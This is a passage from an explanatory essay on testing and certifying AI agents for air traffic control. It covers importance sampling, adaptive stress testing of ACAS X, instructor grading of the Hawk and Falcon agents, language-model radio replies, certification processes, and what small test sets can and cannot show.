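The method saves runs only if researchers know roughly where the failures are. In the invented test above, each safe encounter has a weight of about 2, because safe encounters are half as common in the test as in real traffic. If the agent caused one failure among them, that failure would add 20 times as much to the estimate as the other 50 failures combined. If it caused none, the 5,000 safe encounters would still be compatible with an induced rate of 0.06%, which is 60 times the rate from the dangerous ones.

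Espindle and colleagues therefore began with a million encounters sampled in their natural proportions. They found that most near mid-air collisions with TCAS occurred in encounters where the planned miss distance was already small, so they concentrated on those. Concentrating on such encounters may not work as well for a language model. TCAS decides from positions and speeds, but the Delft agents also failed by misreading a number or leaving out a command. Such mistakes could depend on a call sign or the length of the prompt, and could occur in traffic that looks safe.

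The Delft set is an extreme case of this kind of sampling, because every scenario in it is meant to end in collision. Importance sampling requires that every kind of encounter that could lead to a failure has some chance of appearing in the test. Weights can correct for encounters that appear too often or too rarely, but not for those that never appear.

Running a language model on hundreds of thousands of encounters would be expensive but feasible. If each run took 20 seconds, 500,000 runs would take about 116 days one after another, or a little over a day with 100 running at once. The result would still estimate only how often the agent fails in the simulation. If the simulated pilots respond more reliably than real ones, or the encounter model leaves out a kind of traffic, extra runs won't correct the error. The difference between the risk ratios for TCAS in the US and European models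 shows how much the traffic model can affect the result.

Aviation engineers therefore also test in flight. During the development of ACAS X, a team flew 279 scripted encounters to check the simulation tools, get pilots' reactions and find problems. The flights weren't meant to show that the system met its safety requirements. Later, pilots flew with the system for nine months in ordinary traffic, and those flights showed that parts of its tracking and alerting still needed changes.

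Other methods look for failures without estimating how common they are. Lee and colleagues used *adaptive stress testing* on a prototype of ACAS X. A learning program varies what the simulated pilots do and searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near mid-air collision. It found such a sequence for 18 of 100 starting situations. In one of these, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before one pilot responded, so that pilot began the ordered climb from below the other aircraft.

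The program was searching for failures, so the 18% isn't a failure rate. The search is useful because it shows engineers what to fix, and the team reported its results to the ACAS X developers. A similar search could vary the delays, pilot responses and tool outputs that a language-model agent faces.

### What human instructors noticed

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) asked instructors at the British air traffic service NATS to grade agents much as they grade trainee controllers. The work adapts a basic training course that follows requirements from the UK's aviation regulator. It is part of Project Bluebird, a collaboration between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

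Neither of the two agents tested was a language model. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation program to search for efficient flight paths. Each controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises. Instructors graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination with other sectors, and an assessor then gave an overall verdict on each. The team left out radio communication and human factors.

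In January 2025, Falcon passed only coordination and Hawk passed nothing. The developers used the instructors' comments to improve Hawk, and in August it passed everything except safety. The second round apparently used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new exercises.

The instructors failed Falcon on safety even though its aircraft never lost separation. They found several situations in which it had not *ensured* separation, which requires that the aircraft stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. They also noted six such failures and one unsafe clearance by Hawk, in exercises where its aircraft stayed separated throughout. The Delft scoring rule would count all of these runs as successes.

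Suppose an agent lets an aircraft climb towards another's altitude and plans to stop the climb in time. If the radio works and the pilot responds promptly, the aircraft stay separated and the run scores 1. If a message is late, the same decision could cause a collision. Instructors can criticise the decision after a single run, but a success rate would show the weakness only if the test included enough late messages.

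Carvell and colleagues argue that numerical scores alone can't capture good controlling, because controllers find it hard to express what they do in numbers. They also partly blame academic tests that oversimplify the job for the lack of progress in automating it. Their results support the argument but don't show that instructors can replace large tests, because three exercises totalling 90 minutes are far too short to reveal rare failures.

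The instructors' grades also vary. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means they put the runs in the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is far more agreement than chance would produce, but two instructors could still disagree about a borderline run. Their grades were about as consistent for agents as for trainees.

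Software could measure part of what the instructors noticed. After every command, it could copy the simulation, let the copy run without further instructions, and check whether any aircraft lose separation. The agent in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* is designed to do something similar before it acts. It simulates 15 minutes without communication, changes in wind, and slow pilot responses. It also simulates all the other traffic, because solving one conflict can create a worse one farther along the route. The Bluebird team also plans to develop numerical measures and check them against instructors' judgements.

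### Sounding like a controller

The study of radio conversations by Ghazanfari and colleagues, published in August 2026, shows why a language model's confident wording is poor evidence that it has made the right decision. GPT-5.5 graded replies from nine other models on a scale of 1 to 5. On average, the models scored about 4.1 for both correct use of call signs and brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall grade, scored 4.24 for call signs and 2.86 for correctness.

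A human expert regraded 180 of the replies more generously, giving an average of 3.79 for correctness, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5. The expert still scored correctness lower than call signs and brevity. But there was only one expert, who could see GPT-5.5's grades while working, so the two sets of grades may agree more than if the expert had graded independently.

The models also lacked information that a controller would have, such as live radar and current weather. Their low scores therefore don't show how well they would make decisions with access to a simulator, which the Delft agents had. All the conversations were about one flight around San Francisco Bay, and the pilot never questioned a wrong instruction.

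Automatic measures of similarity would have been misleading. Adding a transcript of another flight to the prompt made the replies of eight of the nine models more similar to the real controller's, but the overall grades GPT-5.5 gave hardly changed. One measure of shared wording ranked the models almost exactly as GPT-5.5 did, with a correlation of 0.93, but for individual replies the correlation was only about 0.5. So a measure can be useful for choosing between models even if it can't show whether a particular instruction is safe to send.

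Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current models should be kept out of the control loop. They suggest using the models to draft routine messages, help in training simulators or screen recorded conversations. This is reasonable for the setup they tested, though a model connected to live traffic data would need a new test. Their main concern is that people may check a fluent instruction less carefully and miss a mistake in it. That concern applies to any agent that explains itself, including the Delft ones.

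### What approval requires

Approval of a collision avoidance system depends on more than a test score. According to Katz and colleagues, standards bodies in the US and Europe first publish the required performance and the decision logic, as pseudocode for TCAS and as program code for ACAS X. Other groups can then evaluate the design independently. Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then approve the equipment and its installation, and issue guidance on pilot training and procedures. Once in use, the system broadcasts a report of every instruction to climb or descend, which analysts can check for problems.

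A language-model agent would be hard to fit into this process. ACAS X chooses its actions by looking up values in a large numerical table, which engineers can inspect and every manufacturer can copy exactly. Researchers have also compressed such tables into small neural networks and proved some of their properties, for example that a network always outputs a climb command when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. Proving similar properties of a language model would be much harder, because it has billions of parameters and accepts almost any text as input. If the agent runs on a company's server, the company could also change the model after approval.

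Katz and colleagues, whose work the FAA funded, expect certifying machine learning to require new regulatory processes that cover the whole system around the model. For an air traffic agent, that system would include its tools, the conflict software, the radio link, the controller and TCAS. A team seeking approval would therefore have to test the whole system and repeat at least some of the tests after changing the model or its prompts.

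### Where a small test is enough

A small set of scenarios is much more useful for rejecting an agent than for approving one. If an agent fails 10% of conflicts, its chance of failing at most one of 120 independent scenarios is about 1 in 22,000. An agent that fails 20 of the 120 has a failure rate with a 95% interval of 11% to 24%, so developers can drop it without running millions of cases. They should also include some quiet traffic, or the test may favour an agent that intervenes too often.

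Small tests are also useful for finding mistakes. A single log can be enough to show that a mistake is possible and how it might be fixed, as with the Delft failures. The 279 test flights had a similar purpose for ACAS X.

An agent that hasn't been shown to be safe on its own can also be useful if it only suggests commands and a controller decides whether to send them. The test should then measure the agent and the controller together, because the controller may miss errors or follow bad advice. Experience with TCAS shows how much safety depends on whether people respond. In European flight data, pilots followed about 90% of its instructions to climb or descend. In the simulations by Espindle and colleagues, the risk ratio was six times as high when one of the two pilots didn't respond.

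Suppose a controller catches 90% of the mistakes made by the agent in the invented example. The agent's failures drop from 0.107 to 0.011 an hour, or about one every four days of continuous work. That is still about 100 times the rate the safety target allows, even if only one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. To meet the target, the controller would have to catch 99.9% of the agent's mistakes.
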